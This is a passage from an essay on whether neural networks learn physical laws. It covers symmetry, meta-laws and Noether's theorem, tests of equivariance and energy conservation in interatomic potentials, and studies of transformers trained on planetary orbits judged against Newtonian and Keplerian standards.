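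For a trained network, a simpler check is probably enough. The researcher fits a formula to the network's outputs in one environment, such as near-circular orbits, and tests whether the same formula and constants describe its outputs in another.

### Laws about laws

A law has a symmetry if some transformation leaves it unchanged. Newton's law of gravitation depends on positions only through the separation of the two bodies, and adding the same vector a to both positions makes no difference:

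|(r₁ + a) − (r₂ + a)| = |r₁ − r₂|

Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, imagines a law under which every charged body is pulled towards the centre of the universe. Shifting all the bodies sideways would break this law, so it is logically possible for a law to depend on location. Physicists have also been wrong about which symmetries hold. They expected the weak nuclear force to work the same way in a mirror because the familiar forces do, but experiments showed that it does not.

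The physicist Eugene Wigner thought of symmetries as laws that the laws of nature have to obey. In his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), he called a symmetry a "superprinciple" that is related to laws as laws are related to events. The fact that space has no preferred direction limits which laws are possible, just as the law of gravitation limits which motions are possible.

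Van Fraassen, who denies that there are laws, still gives symmetry a central role. He thinks symmetries belong to the models that scientists build, and that nothing in nature has to enforce them. For him, the main principle behind them is that essentially similar problems must have essentially similar solutions. For example, a good model treats two situations alike if they differ only in which way the laboratory faces.

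Lange thinks there might be meta-laws, which constrain the laws of nature themselves. If every force treats all directions alike, this symmetry could be a byproduct of what the forces happen to be, or it could be a requirement on them. It is a requirement, and therefore a meta-law, if an additional force would also have treated all directions alike. Meta-laws hold under suppositions about the laws, just as laws hold under suppositions about events (this is nomic stability, one level up). Lange doesn't claim that there are any meta-laws and leaves that question to physics.

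Neural networks offer a close parallel. Some architectures require rotational symmetry because they are equivariant by construction, so rotating the input rotates the output whatever the weights are. Other networks could treat directions differently but learn from their data not to, which makes the symmetry a byproduct. To tell the two apart, a researcher could train both on planets in a steady wind from one side. The unconstrained network could learn the wind's effect, but the equivariant one could not unless it received the wind's direction as an input.

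### Noether's theorem

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that, under certain conditions, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity. A symmetry is continuous if its transformations can be as small as one likes, which is true of rotations but not of mirror reflection. The conserved quantity is energy for symmetry under shifts in time, momentum for shifts in space, and angular momentum for rotations.

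The case of momentum is short enough to derive here. Suppose two bodies on a line have a potential energy U that depends only on x₁ − x₂. Moving both by the same small distance leaves U unchanged, so

∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂ = 0

The force on each body is minus the derivative of U with respect to its position, so the two forces add up to zero. Force is the rate of change of momentum, so the total momentum stays constant.

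The symmetry can also be derived from the conservation law, which makes it puzzling that physicists usually say the symmetry explains the conservation law. Lange answers that the symmetries would have held even under laws of motion that did not conserve these quantities. His example, from Wigner, is the world where F = mv. This law is the same at all places and times and in all directions, but the world has no conserved energy or angular momentum.

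Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, argues that this answer conflates two kinds of symmetry. Noether's theorem concerns the symmetry of the action, a number computed for a system's whole path, and the law F = mv does not come from an action of the required kind. The symmetry that survives in a world with that law belongs to the equation of motion, and it does not by itself produce a conserved quantity. If Shi is right, Lange has not found a symmetry that explains conservation and also still holds where conservation fails. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels also doubt that physics supports meta-laws as strongly as people usually suggest. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, tries to give Humeans their own account of why symmetries have this special role.

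For networks, the important point is that a symmetric law need not conserve anything. Lange mentions a body moving through a uniform viscous liquid. The equation is the same everywhere and always, yet the body loses energy and momentum, because friction does not come from a potential energy. A network's errors can have the same effect in reverse. Suppose a network has learned a spring-like pull towards the centre with a 1% sideways error:

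F = (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

If the body's position rotates, this force rotates with it exactly. But when a body of unit mass circles anticlockwise, the sideways part always pushes it forwards. Its energy grows by about 6% per revolution and so doubles in eleven.

### Measuring symmetry and conservation

The test for symmetry is the equivariance error. If f is the network and g is a transformation such as a rotation, the error is

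|f(gx) − g f(x)| / |f(x)|

Suppose a network returns a force of (−1, 0) for a planet at (1, 0). After a quarter turn the planet is at (0, 1), and the force should be (0, −1). If the network returns (0.03, −0.98), the error is 0.036, or 3.6% of the force's magnitude. The researcher averages this error over many positions and rotations. She doesn't need to know the true force, because the test compares the network's outputs only with each other.

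For conservation, she runs the network's predictions forward and records how much the total energy changes. A faster check uses the Jacobian J, the table of how much each component of the force changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces come from a potential energy, J is symmetric about its diagonal. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure the asymmetry as

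λ = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖

where J_anti is half the difference between J and its mirror image across the diagonal, and the bars stand for the overall size of a table. The value is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no conservative part. For the spring with a sideways error, λ is almost exactly 0.01. That sounds harmless, but on a circular orbit the error never averages out.

### Networks that predict the forces between atoms

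Much of the evidence comes from chemistry. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on each atom and moving all the atoms a small step, much as the force program moves a planet. Accurate quantum calculations of these forces are slow, so researchers train networks to reproduce their results. Some networks predict the energy and calculate the forces as its derivatives, which guarantees that the forces are conservative. Others predict the forces directly, which is typically two to three times as fast because it skips the derivatives.

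Bigi and colleagues trained a network called PET in both ways on data about liquid water. The direct version's force errors were about 30% larger than the other version's, but its λ was only 0.004. ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct model that had not trained on this dataset, had a λ of 0.015. They then simulated isolated water, whose temperature should stay close to 300 kelvin. With direct PET it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and with ORB about ten times as fast. Some of the runs lasted 1,000 picoseconds, long enough for the error to become very large.

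Simulations often include a thermostat, an algorithm that corrects the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. A thermostat that acted strongly on each atom kept the temperature in the direct PET simulation within about 0.1 degrees of the target, but it also made the water diffuse about five times more slowly. A thermostat that rescaled all the velocities together kept ORB's average temperature within about a degree of the target, but checking only that average would not have revealed that the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

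Networks learn rotational symmetry much more easily than energy conservation. Neither version of PET has rotational symmetry built in, and both learn it from randomly rotated copies of the training data. Bigi and colleagues point out that no similar method works for energy conservation, which concerns the derivatives of the forces and not the inputs. One could penalise λ during training, but computing it exactly takes several evaluations for every atom. They recommend a network that predicts forces both directly and from the energy. Their simulations used the direct forces at most steps and applied a correction from the energy-based forces at every eighth step. The results were practically indistinguishable from those of fully conservative simulations, and the simulation was only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone.

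Later work has mostly confirmed that small rotational errors do little damage. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) finds that these errors have almost no effect on the overall spectrum of vibrations in a crystal. It also notes that many standard quantum calculations break rotational symmetry too, because they use a grid. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trace the symmetry through the layers of two unconstrained networks and conclude that building in only the minimum necessary constraint improves stability and accuracy while keeping most of the networks' flexibility.

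*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) scores 64 pretrained models on 14 tests that need no quantum calculations for comparison. A perfect model scores 1 on each test, and the score falls towards 0 as the error grows. The energy test below moves one atom along a bond and compares the force with the slope of the energy. The reversal test runs a simulation forwards, reverses every velocity and checks whether the atoms return to where they started.

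| Model | Source of forces | Rotation | Energy | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | Energy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Energy | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| eSEN-sm-direct | Direct | 0.932 | 0.006 | 0.993 |
| ORB-v3 (conservative) | Energy | 0.000 | 0.823 | 0.765 |
| ORB-v3 (direct) | Direct | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.707 |

PET-OAM-XL passes the energy test and fails on rotation, while eSEN-sm-direct does roughly the opposite, so neither test can replace the other. The two ORB-v3 models share the same underlying network, so they give the clearest evidence that the source of the forces matters. The reversal test provides little evidence about energy conservation, because a system retraces its path when its velocities are reversed if the forces depend only on position, as they do even in the spring with the sideways error.

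The scores of zero for rotation make the errors look worse than they are. Hänseroth and Dreßler calculate each score as exp(−d/s), where d is the error and s is a scale they chose for the test. For symmetry, s is 0.001, so an error of 0.01 scores less than 0.0001. A score of zero is therefore compatible with the small practical effects that the other studies report. With this scale, the score is useful for detecting whether a symmetry is exact but is a poor guide to whether a violation matters.

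Mirror reflections need a separate test. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 on rotation but 0.035 on a test of mirror symmetry, because its design does not enforce that symmetry. The sideways force on the spring also stays the same under rotation but not under reflection, which turns its counterclockwise push into a clockwise one.

### The right symmetry and the wrong law

A network can pass all these tests even if it has learned the wrong law. For example, inverse-cube attraction is the same in every direction and comes from a potential energy of −1/(2r²) per unit mass. A network that had learned it perfectly would have no equivariance error, a λ of zero and no drift in its own energy.

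A researcher can detect that this network has the wrong law by checking whether the energy given by Newton's formula, v²/2 − 1/r, drifts. For a body released from rest at radius 2, this energy starts at −0.5. Under inverse-cube attraction, it falls to −0.625 by the time the body reaches radius 1, a change of 25%. But this test works only because the researcher has put the right law into the formula.

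Inverse-square and inverse-cube attraction also differ under a broader class of changes, which includes rescaling distance and time. Under inverse-square attraction, making an orbit four times as wide gives another possible orbit if it takes eight times as long. Under inverse-cube attraction, it has to take sixteen times as long. A force passes the inverse-square version of this symmetry test only if it falls to a sixteenth at four times the distance, which is very nearly the inverse-square law itself. Symmetry tests are most useful for ruling out laws, because a test strict enough to single out one law comes close to checking that law directly.

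An architecture with built-in symmetry raises a different objection, since it passes the rotation test with random weights, before any training. Hänseroth and Dreßler accept this and treat the test, for such models, as a check that the code is correct. The source of the symmetry doesn't matter to someone who only wants reliable simulations. But passing the test doesn't show that the network learned the symmetry, so a researcher who wants to know what it has learned should test what the architecture leaves open, such as how the force varies with distance. A low error on the rotation test is stronger evidence of learning for an unconstrained network, especially on orientations absent from its training data.

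Translation is harder to test on planets, because orbital records usually place the Sun at the origin. If the planet's position is the network's only input, changing it from (1, 0) to (2, 0) doubles the planet's distance from the Sun, so the force should fall to a quarter rather than stay the same. The translation test works only if the Sun's position is also an input and the test shifts both bodies by the same amount.

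Even then, a network that always saw the Sun at the origin could have ignored the Sun's position without losing accuracy. After a shift, such a network would predict that the planet falls towards the origin, which is now empty. This failure would show that it has not learned translation symmetry, but it would be weak evidence against its having learned the inverse-square relation, because nothing in its training distinguished the Sun's position from the origin. In Woodward's terms, the relation it learned is invariant under changes to the planet's position but not to the Sun's. Training on randomly shifted copies of the records would probably widen the range of changes under which the relation is invariant, as training on rotated copies does for the models of atoms.

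## Networks trained on planetary orbits, judged by each standard

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's formula for gravity from a network trained on real planetary positions, but they had built much of Newton's mechanics into it. The training data covered 30 years and 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network computes a pull between each pair of bodies and, following Newton's third law, applies it equally and in opposite directions to the two. Following his second law, it divides the total pull on each body by an adjustable number that plays the role of mass. A symbolic regression then tried over a hundred million formulas for the pull, and the inverse-square law gave the best balance of accuracy and shortness.

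Orbits calculated from the formula the search found were more accurate than the network's own, which strayed from the real ones after several months. Refitting the masses with the formula reduced their average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. So the network had learned only an approximation to the law, and the search got from there to the law itself by favoring short formulas. Lemos and colleagues think no method can discover a theory without some assumptions. Later researchers have tried to find out how few assumptions are enough.

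### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer on 10 million simulated planetary systems without giving it any physics. Each system has a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and one to ten planets, which don't attract each other. Each sequence lists the positions of all the bodies at intervals of either a week or six months.

The network's R² on new systems was more than 0.9999, but repeating a planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against the mean position of each orbit, so the squared errors are more informative. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position at one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

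Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation,

M = E − e sin E

where M increases evenly with time, e is the ellipse's elongation and E is an angle that fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. Their simulator is therefore closer to the ellipse program than to the force program. The orbits do obey Newton's law, but no comet escapes and no planet disturbs another, so very little in the record favours Newton's description over Kepler's.

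### What a network learns from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had come to organise orbits by their Newtonian state, which consists of relative position, relative velocity and the two masses. The probe is easier to explain with a walker on a line of five squares, who starts on the first and can step left, step right or stay put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. The researcher labels each square 0 or 1 at random, trains a copy of the network a little further on 100 sequences labelled by the square they end on, and records the labels it gives to other sequences. She does this 100 times, with a fresh copy and new random labels each time.

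The copies respect state if they give the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and distinguish state if they tend to give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly and never distinguish it. A transformer trained on the walker's moves predicted only legal moves, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

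An orbit's state consists of six continuous numbers, so two states are almost never identical and the probe has to measure how similar they are. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a weighted sum of the six numbers, with new weights for each dataset. They trained a copy of the network on each dataset and measured how close each copy's outputs were for pairs of new inputs. They then did the same with an oracle, a simple model that received the six numbers directly. If the network generalised from Newtonian state, it would give similar outputs for the same pairs as the oracle. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

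In Goodman's terms, the probe tests which predicates a network projects from a few instances to new ones. It does not depend on how the network stores the state, which is an advantage over examining the network's internals. But it tests the network after further training on a new task, and a network could in principle compute orbits by Newton's method and still fail to reuse that method for any other task.

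The same researchers found that their networks for the board game Othello were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. The networks seem to keep the information needed to predict the next move and lose some of the rest. A network trained on orbits would plausibly lose a planet's mass, because it has no effect on the planet's own path.

### Five formulas for one force

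Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further on the force itself, using about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They then ran a symbolic regression on its outputs for five random samples. In the results below, r is the distance, m₁ the planet's mass and m₂ the star's.

| Sample | Formula recovered, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
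| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

From the oracle's outputs, the same search found m₁m₂/r² all five times.

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Those three also stay between 0.54 and 1 whatever the masses are, while the planets' masses alone make the true force vary by a factor of up to 10,000. Calling the five formulas laws of gravity slightly overstates what they are. A search for short formulas always returns one, and when the network's outputs are mostly noise it will return a different formula for each sample, so the network may well have had no force law of any kind.

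The comparison with the oracle isn't quite fair, because the oracle received the planet's mass, which the network could hardly infer from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies then move visibly around their common centre, the lighter one on the wider path, so the masses can be inferred from their positions. The search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

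### Damage from further training

All these tests changed the network's weights, which may have erased what the researchers were looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the weights. They fitted a linear probe to a late layer and tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. The probe's outputs had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear map from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. After further training of the whole network, its outputs had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

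They also found that further training made a planet's speed and distance harder to read from the network, but did not make the masses harder to read. They attribute this to narrow data. The planets in our solar system all orbit the Sun, so the star's mass never varies, and further training on them does little to make the network preserve anything more general. This may explain why the network gave poor force vectors for those planets, but it does not explain the five formulas, which came from systems with many different stars.

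The reading of 0.91 should also be discounted somewhat, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the same 50 test sets, and the probe's typical error was still about 25%. The formula they extracted from the probe has a 1/r² term but adds another expression in r and m₂, so it isn't Newton's law. Still, their results are good evidence that the failure Vafa and colleagues found doesn't prove that the original network lacks force information.

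Further training can also make a network seem to have already learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues' linear probe had a typical error of 140% for a simulated supernova, which their networks predicted badly. Further training of the whole network brought the error down to 18%, but that figure reflects what the network learned during the test.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to the way the transformer receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had assigned each of the 7,000 bins its own list of 768 adjustable numbers. These start out random, so neighbouring bins have nothing in common until training makes them similar. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from these numbers back to the coordinates, the R² was only about 0.86. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which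 is more than the radius of Saturn's orbit. Under this map, a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clumps.

Liu and colleagues probably overstate their case when they argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, let alone forces. The network's predictions are far more accurate than its map, so the network must encode the information in some other form, and Internò and colleagues could read the force moderately well from a later layer. But a poor map presumably makes any law that involves distance harder to learn.

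Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler task with sine waves, halving the number of bins cut the unexplained part of the coordinates by a factor of about 2.5. Liu and colleagues instead dropped the bins and fed in the coordinates directly. Small errors then compounded until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this. With a suitable noise level, raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

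They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The training orbits had GM fixed at 1, elongations up to 0.8 and a time step of 0.2, the same units and step as in the toy programs. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse (its two half-axes and a vector pointing towards the closest approach).

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
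|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Worse |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Better |

The change is gradual between these context lengths. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one. In their view, the long-range predictions are better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Limiting the network to two positions gives it a hint from physics, since two positions are all that the force program needs. The hint is modest compared with what Lemos and colleagues built in, and it does not require the network to use Newton's method. Because GM never varies, two positions and the time between them determine the ellipse, so the network could still have made its predictions by computing the ellipse. The result is more interesting because the network had this alternative.

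### Readable quantities and used ones

A linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. There are two reasons to take this limitation seriously when the quantity is a force.

One is that an accurate predictor makes some of the force readable for free. Its last layer has to contain the next position r₂ in a form that a linear map can extract. If the last two positions r₁ and r₀ are still readable there too, then so is

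(r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀) / (Δt)²

which is the average acceleration over the step. For a circular orbit at radius 1, this gives 99.7% of the true force, however the network arrived at r₂. It can't account for the whole result, though. On the tightest and most elongated orbit in Liu and colleagues' data, a planet can move from 0.1 to 0.41 units from the star in one step, while the force falls from 100 to about 6. The formula is useless there, and a probe that reaches 0.999 on such data must be picking up something else. The contrast between the two context lengths is also hard to explain this way, since both networks have the last two positions available.

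The other reason is that a search for a conserved quantity can find one that correlates strongly with energy even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) ran such a search on networks that predict video of a swinging pendulum. In three trained networks, the quantity it found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. In six networks with random weights, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91.

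Bao therefore intervened by pushing the network's internal state, at every step of a forecast, back to where the quantity had its original value. This lowered the error in all three trained networks, by 2.9% to 3.5%, while holding a random quantity constant usually raised it. The effect is small, and in one network 3 of the 20 random quantities did better than the real one. But an intervention is the right kind of test, and one could apply it to forces. Doubling the force in the two-position network's activations for a planet at radius 1 should move the predicted position about 0.04 closer to the star if the network uses that force, and leave the prediction unchanged if the force is only a by-product.

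### The verdicts

The table applies the four standards to the network that Vafa and colleagues trained and to the two extremes in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A verdict is marked "measured" if researchers ran the test or something close to it, and "predicted" if it follows from the training data, the input or the toy programs.

| Standard | Vafa and colleagues' network | Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Liu and colleagues, 2 positions |
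|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the whole domain | Measured: very good on new ellipses. Predicted: poor on comets | Measured: good on new ellipses. Predicted: poor on comets | Measured: good for a few steps, worse over long runs. Predicted: fair on comets |
| Short description | Measured for forces only: no common formula | Predicted: short for ellipses, longer with each new kind of motion | Predicted: short for all motion around one star |
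| Unrealised cases | Predicted: fails after a kick | Predicted: fails after a kick, unclear for a heavier star | Predicted: recovers from a kick, fails for a heavier star |
| Invariance under rotation | Predicted: approximate at best | Predicted: approximate | Predicted: approximate |

Most of the measured entries concern accuracy on familiar orbits, where all three networks do well. The firmest prediction is that the two-position network fails for a heavier star. Two positions are compatible with any stellar mass, so the network cannot detect the change, and neither can the force program with the Sun's mass in its code. The 100-position network receives enough information to detect it. But it trained only on stars of one mass, so it may have learned to infer a planet's speed from the size of its orbit, which would give the wrong answer for a heavier star.

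By the description-length standard, the bit count for Vafa and colleagues' network is weak evidence that it learned a law, because it shows only that the network could compress its data. The five formulas are stronger evidence against the network, but they describe the forces it predicted after further training, not its orbit predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not yield an equation, so it is a guess that the two-position network has a short description. Its rule must also be longer than the single line of the force program, since that line would produce large errors on the close passes.

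*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the last two rows. The team trained transformers of the same size on 100,000 two-body systems, about 1% as many as Vafa and colleagues used. To test for unrealised cases, they trained each network further on 25 known forces per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones. The score is 1 if every predicted force points at the star and 0 if the predicted forces are on average at right angles to that direction. The plain network scored 0.34 on ordinary orbits and 0.27 when the star's mass doubled. The best of nine variants, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how its internal state changes over time, scored 0.54 and 0.41.

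These scores support the finding that such networks do not readily reuse Newton's law, although each comes from a single training run. They are a weaker test of whether a network has learned the law itself, because the force points at the star whatever the star's mass. A network could predict the direction correctly after the mass doubled and still get the strength of the force wrong.

To test invariance, Christou and colleagues measured how far each planet's angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted over 128 predicted steps. The plain network's average drift was 92% of a reference value taken from the true orbit, so its predictions violated Kepler's rule of equal areas as well as Newton's law. Training it to output angular momentum as a side task halved the drift and cut the average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14, although the plain network's error varied enormously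 between training runs. On rotated systems, an added component that handles distances and directions symmetrically had about half the error of a general-purpose component of the same size. With a hundred times more data, the plain network might have done much better on both tests.

### Whether an ellipse is a law

Liu and colleagues describe their 100-position network as a curve-fitter and contrast it with a physicist, which seems unfair to Kepler. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a better distinction, between two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth path through the recorded angles. The other works out where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the angles from those positions. Only the first is curve-fitting in the usual sense, and a network that computes the axes and orientation of an ellipse is doing something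 much more like the second.

The mathematics also puts Kepler closer to Newton than the contrast suggests. Suppose a planet follows the ellipse r = p/(1 + e cos φ) and the line from the star sweeps out area at the constant rate h/2. Its acceleration is then directed at the star and has the size

h²/(p r²)

so an inverse-square force is already implicit in the ellipse and the rule of equal areas. If h²/p is the same for every planet, which is what Kepler's third law requires, it equals GM and a single force law covers them all. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square Law* (2026) notes that historically the argument ran in this direction, from orbits to force, while modern textbooks usually start with the force.

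On the best-system account, a network that has learned Kepler's ellipses has learned a derived law. A purely behavioural standard also counts it as having learned a law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which tests video models on swinging lamps, counts a law as learned when the model's response obeys it in unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the model. By that standard, the 100-position network has learned Kepler's laws, at least approximately, for bound orbits around a star of one particular mass.

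It remains doubtful whether the network uses the ellipse to make its predictions, because any accurate predictor will show some of Kepler's regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network trained on simulated orbits whose internal frequencies fall with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, where Kepler's third law gives −1.5. The match is close, but any network that tracks planets must match their periods, which follow the third law. The same caution applies to the ellipse parameters in Liu and colleagues' network until someone changes them and sees the predicted path change to match.

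If the network does use the ellipse, it lacks the range of Newton's laws. Even this difference may be less clear than it looks, because the formula for the ellipse also describes the path of an escaping comet when e is greater than 1, although the timing then follows a different equation. Liu and colleagues trained on values of e up to 0.8 and only conjecture about higher values. Testing their network on a comet with e equal to 1.2 would be a simple way to find out whether it has learned the whole formula or only the part that applies to planets.

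## Whether a network can pass one test and fail another

If the four standards measured the same thing, a researcher could run the easiest test and skip the others. The orbit transformers don't settle whether the standards do, because most of the verdicts on them are predictions. Experiments on networks with different pieces of physics built in give more direct evidence.

### Bounded energy and reversed gravity

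Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained networks to predict the next positions and momenta of three bodies that attract each other. They then ran each network for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon, and measured how far the energy of the predicted motion strayed from its starting value:

D = |E(t) − E(0)| / |E(0)|

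Here E is the true formula for the energy, not one the network learned. The researchers also reversed the sign of the gravitational constant G, which the networks receive as an input, so that the bodies should repel each other. A network counts as following the reversed law if its predicted paths are closer to the true repelling paths than to the attracting ones. The researchers scored this over only 150 steps because three-body motion is chaotic.

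Some of the networks had one or both of two built-in structures. One is a learned energy. The network computes a single number H from the positions q and momenta p, and the motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

H stays constant along an exact solution of these equations. A computer approximates the solution in finite steps, and many stepping methods make H drift up or down. A symplectic integrator is a stepping method that, under certain conditions, keeps a quantity very close to H almost constant for an extremely long time.

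The other structure concerns G. A factored network computes the energy of attraction as G times a learned function of the positions, so the force is proportional to G. An unfactored network can use G in any way that fits the training data.

| Network | Learned energy, symplectic steps | Force proportional to G | Energy drift after 2,000 steps | Follows reversed gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | No | No | Over 10,000 | No |
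| Symplectic | Yes | No | 3.9 | No |
| Factored graph network | No | Yes | Over 10,000 | Yes |
| Factored symplectic | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because each structure brings one ability without the other. But the bounded drift is still large. A drift of 3.9 means that the energy is wrong by 390% of its starting value, which is too large an error to call the energy conserved. The ranking also depends on when the drift is measured. In a separate comparison, a network that learned rates of change without an energy function had a drift of 0.08 after 100 steps, against 0.40 for the symplectic network. By step 1,000, the first network's drift had passed 10,000, while the symplectic network's was 4.3.

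The weakest entry in the table is the graph network, which adds up a learned effect for each pair of bodies. Its forecasts diverge, and Wang and colleagues call its success with reversed gravity "descriptive" because they had not verified that its short forecasts were sound. Their evidence from coupled oscillators is cleaner, since no model diverged there. At a negative coupling absent from training, the factored models had an error of about 0.0035 and the unfactored ones 0.985. Models with an energy function kept the true energy to within 0.1%, while the others were off by more than 30%. The energy results differed because the researchers had added a small force to the training data that no energy function can produce, like the sideways push on the spring in the section on invariance. Without the added force, both kinds of model kept the energy nearly constant.

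The factored networks did not learn that reversing G reverses the force, because their force is proportional to G whatever they learn. Even random weights would pass that part of the test. The networks did have to learn how strong the force is at each distance, and they did so fairly well, with squared errors between 0.03 and 0.18 of the variance of the true paths.

The unfactored network's failure under reversed gravity also doesn't show that it lacks the law of attraction, because reversed gravity is a counterlegal and Lange's account doesn't require a law to hold under counterlegals. The network's error on the reversed case rose from 0.76 with 32 training runs to 2.67 with 512, presumably because the extra runs reinforced a response that was correct for attraction. An unstructured network trained on both signs of G did follow the reversal, but its long forecasts still diverged.

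### A good fit with the wrong rule

The factored networks succeeded only because the researchers had built in the right power of G. Wang and colleagues also tried a world where the force is proportional to G², so that reversing G changes nothing. A network with the linear rule fitted the training data from this world almost as well, with an error of 0.014 against 0.010 in the ordinary world. When they reversed G, it wrongly predicted a reversal, with an error of 0.343 against 0.022 for a network with G² built in.

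The training error did not reveal this, but it did reveal a different mistake. A network that allowed only pairwise forces was trained on a world with a three-body force, and its error was 0.43 even on familiar cases.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. The rules "force proportional to G" and "force proportional to |G|" agree for every positive G, so no record of attractive gravity can distinguish them. With queries restricted to positive values, Wang and colleagues could identify the right rule among four candidates only half the time, but a single query at G = −1 was enough every time. Such a query is easy to run in a simulator, but nobody can run it with real gravity. With electric forces, one can reverse the direction of the force by swapping a positive charge for a negative one.

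*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) raises a related difficulty about single events. Suppose someone pushes a puck to the left while an unrecorded draught is blowing, and it lands 3 centimetres beyond the expected place. Knowing exactly how pucks tend to respond to each push is not enough to work out where this one would have gone if pushed to the right, because the draught might have affected it differently. Here too, accurate prediction needs an added assumption about how causes combine. If pushes and draughts act as separate forces, one can apply the same 3-centimetre shift to the prediction for the push to the right. In smooth systems the error in doing so is proportional to the square of the time elapsed, so the method works best over short times.

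### Water and charged particles

In a follow-up, *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (October 2026), Wang, Priye and colleagues tested models of shallow water and two systems of charged particles. They trained the water models with gravity set to 1.0 and tested them at 1.5. The factored model's error was 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹, no larger than on familiar cases. A control with no fixed rule for gravity had an error of 1.06, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Yet the control's energy stayed within 0.01% of its starting value for 50,000 steps.

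This failure bears more directly on Lange's account than reversed gravity does, because the strength of gravity at a planet's surface is an accidental fact that depends on the planet's mass and size. But gravity never varied in the control's training data, so the control could not have learned from that data how a change in gravity affects the outcome.

The opposite failure occurred with one model of a ring-shaped cavity, where charged particles exchange energy with an electromagnetic field. The model passed the counterfactual tests, but all its runs diverged within 50,000 steps. Its learned energy flattened out far from the training data, so the field could grow enormously while that energy hardly changed. The researchers fixed this by requiring the field's energy to rise steeply in every direction. Conserving a learned energy is therefore not enough for stability, though the title of the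 September paper might suggest that it is.

The two abilities are not always separate. In the cavity, an unfactored model diverged in four of five runs, even with the improved energy, because it learned the force on the particles separately from their effect on the field. The learned force and effect did not quite balance, and the mismatch added energy on every cycle. Factoring therefore contributed to stability in the cavity, whereas in the water the researchers could remove gravity's fixed role without losing stability.

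Compression and conservation also conflict in the follow-up, which scores models with the Bayesian information criterion, a close relative of MDL that adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. In a cavity that conserves energy, a model with a slight energy leak scored better by 29 points, or about 21 bits. The leak removes 6% of the field's energy over 500 steps and 99.8% over 50,000. This is a weak case against compression, since the result depended on one of the five training runs and much longer training almost eliminated the leak. Still, it shows that a tiny advantage on a short record can favour a rule with absurd long-term consequences.

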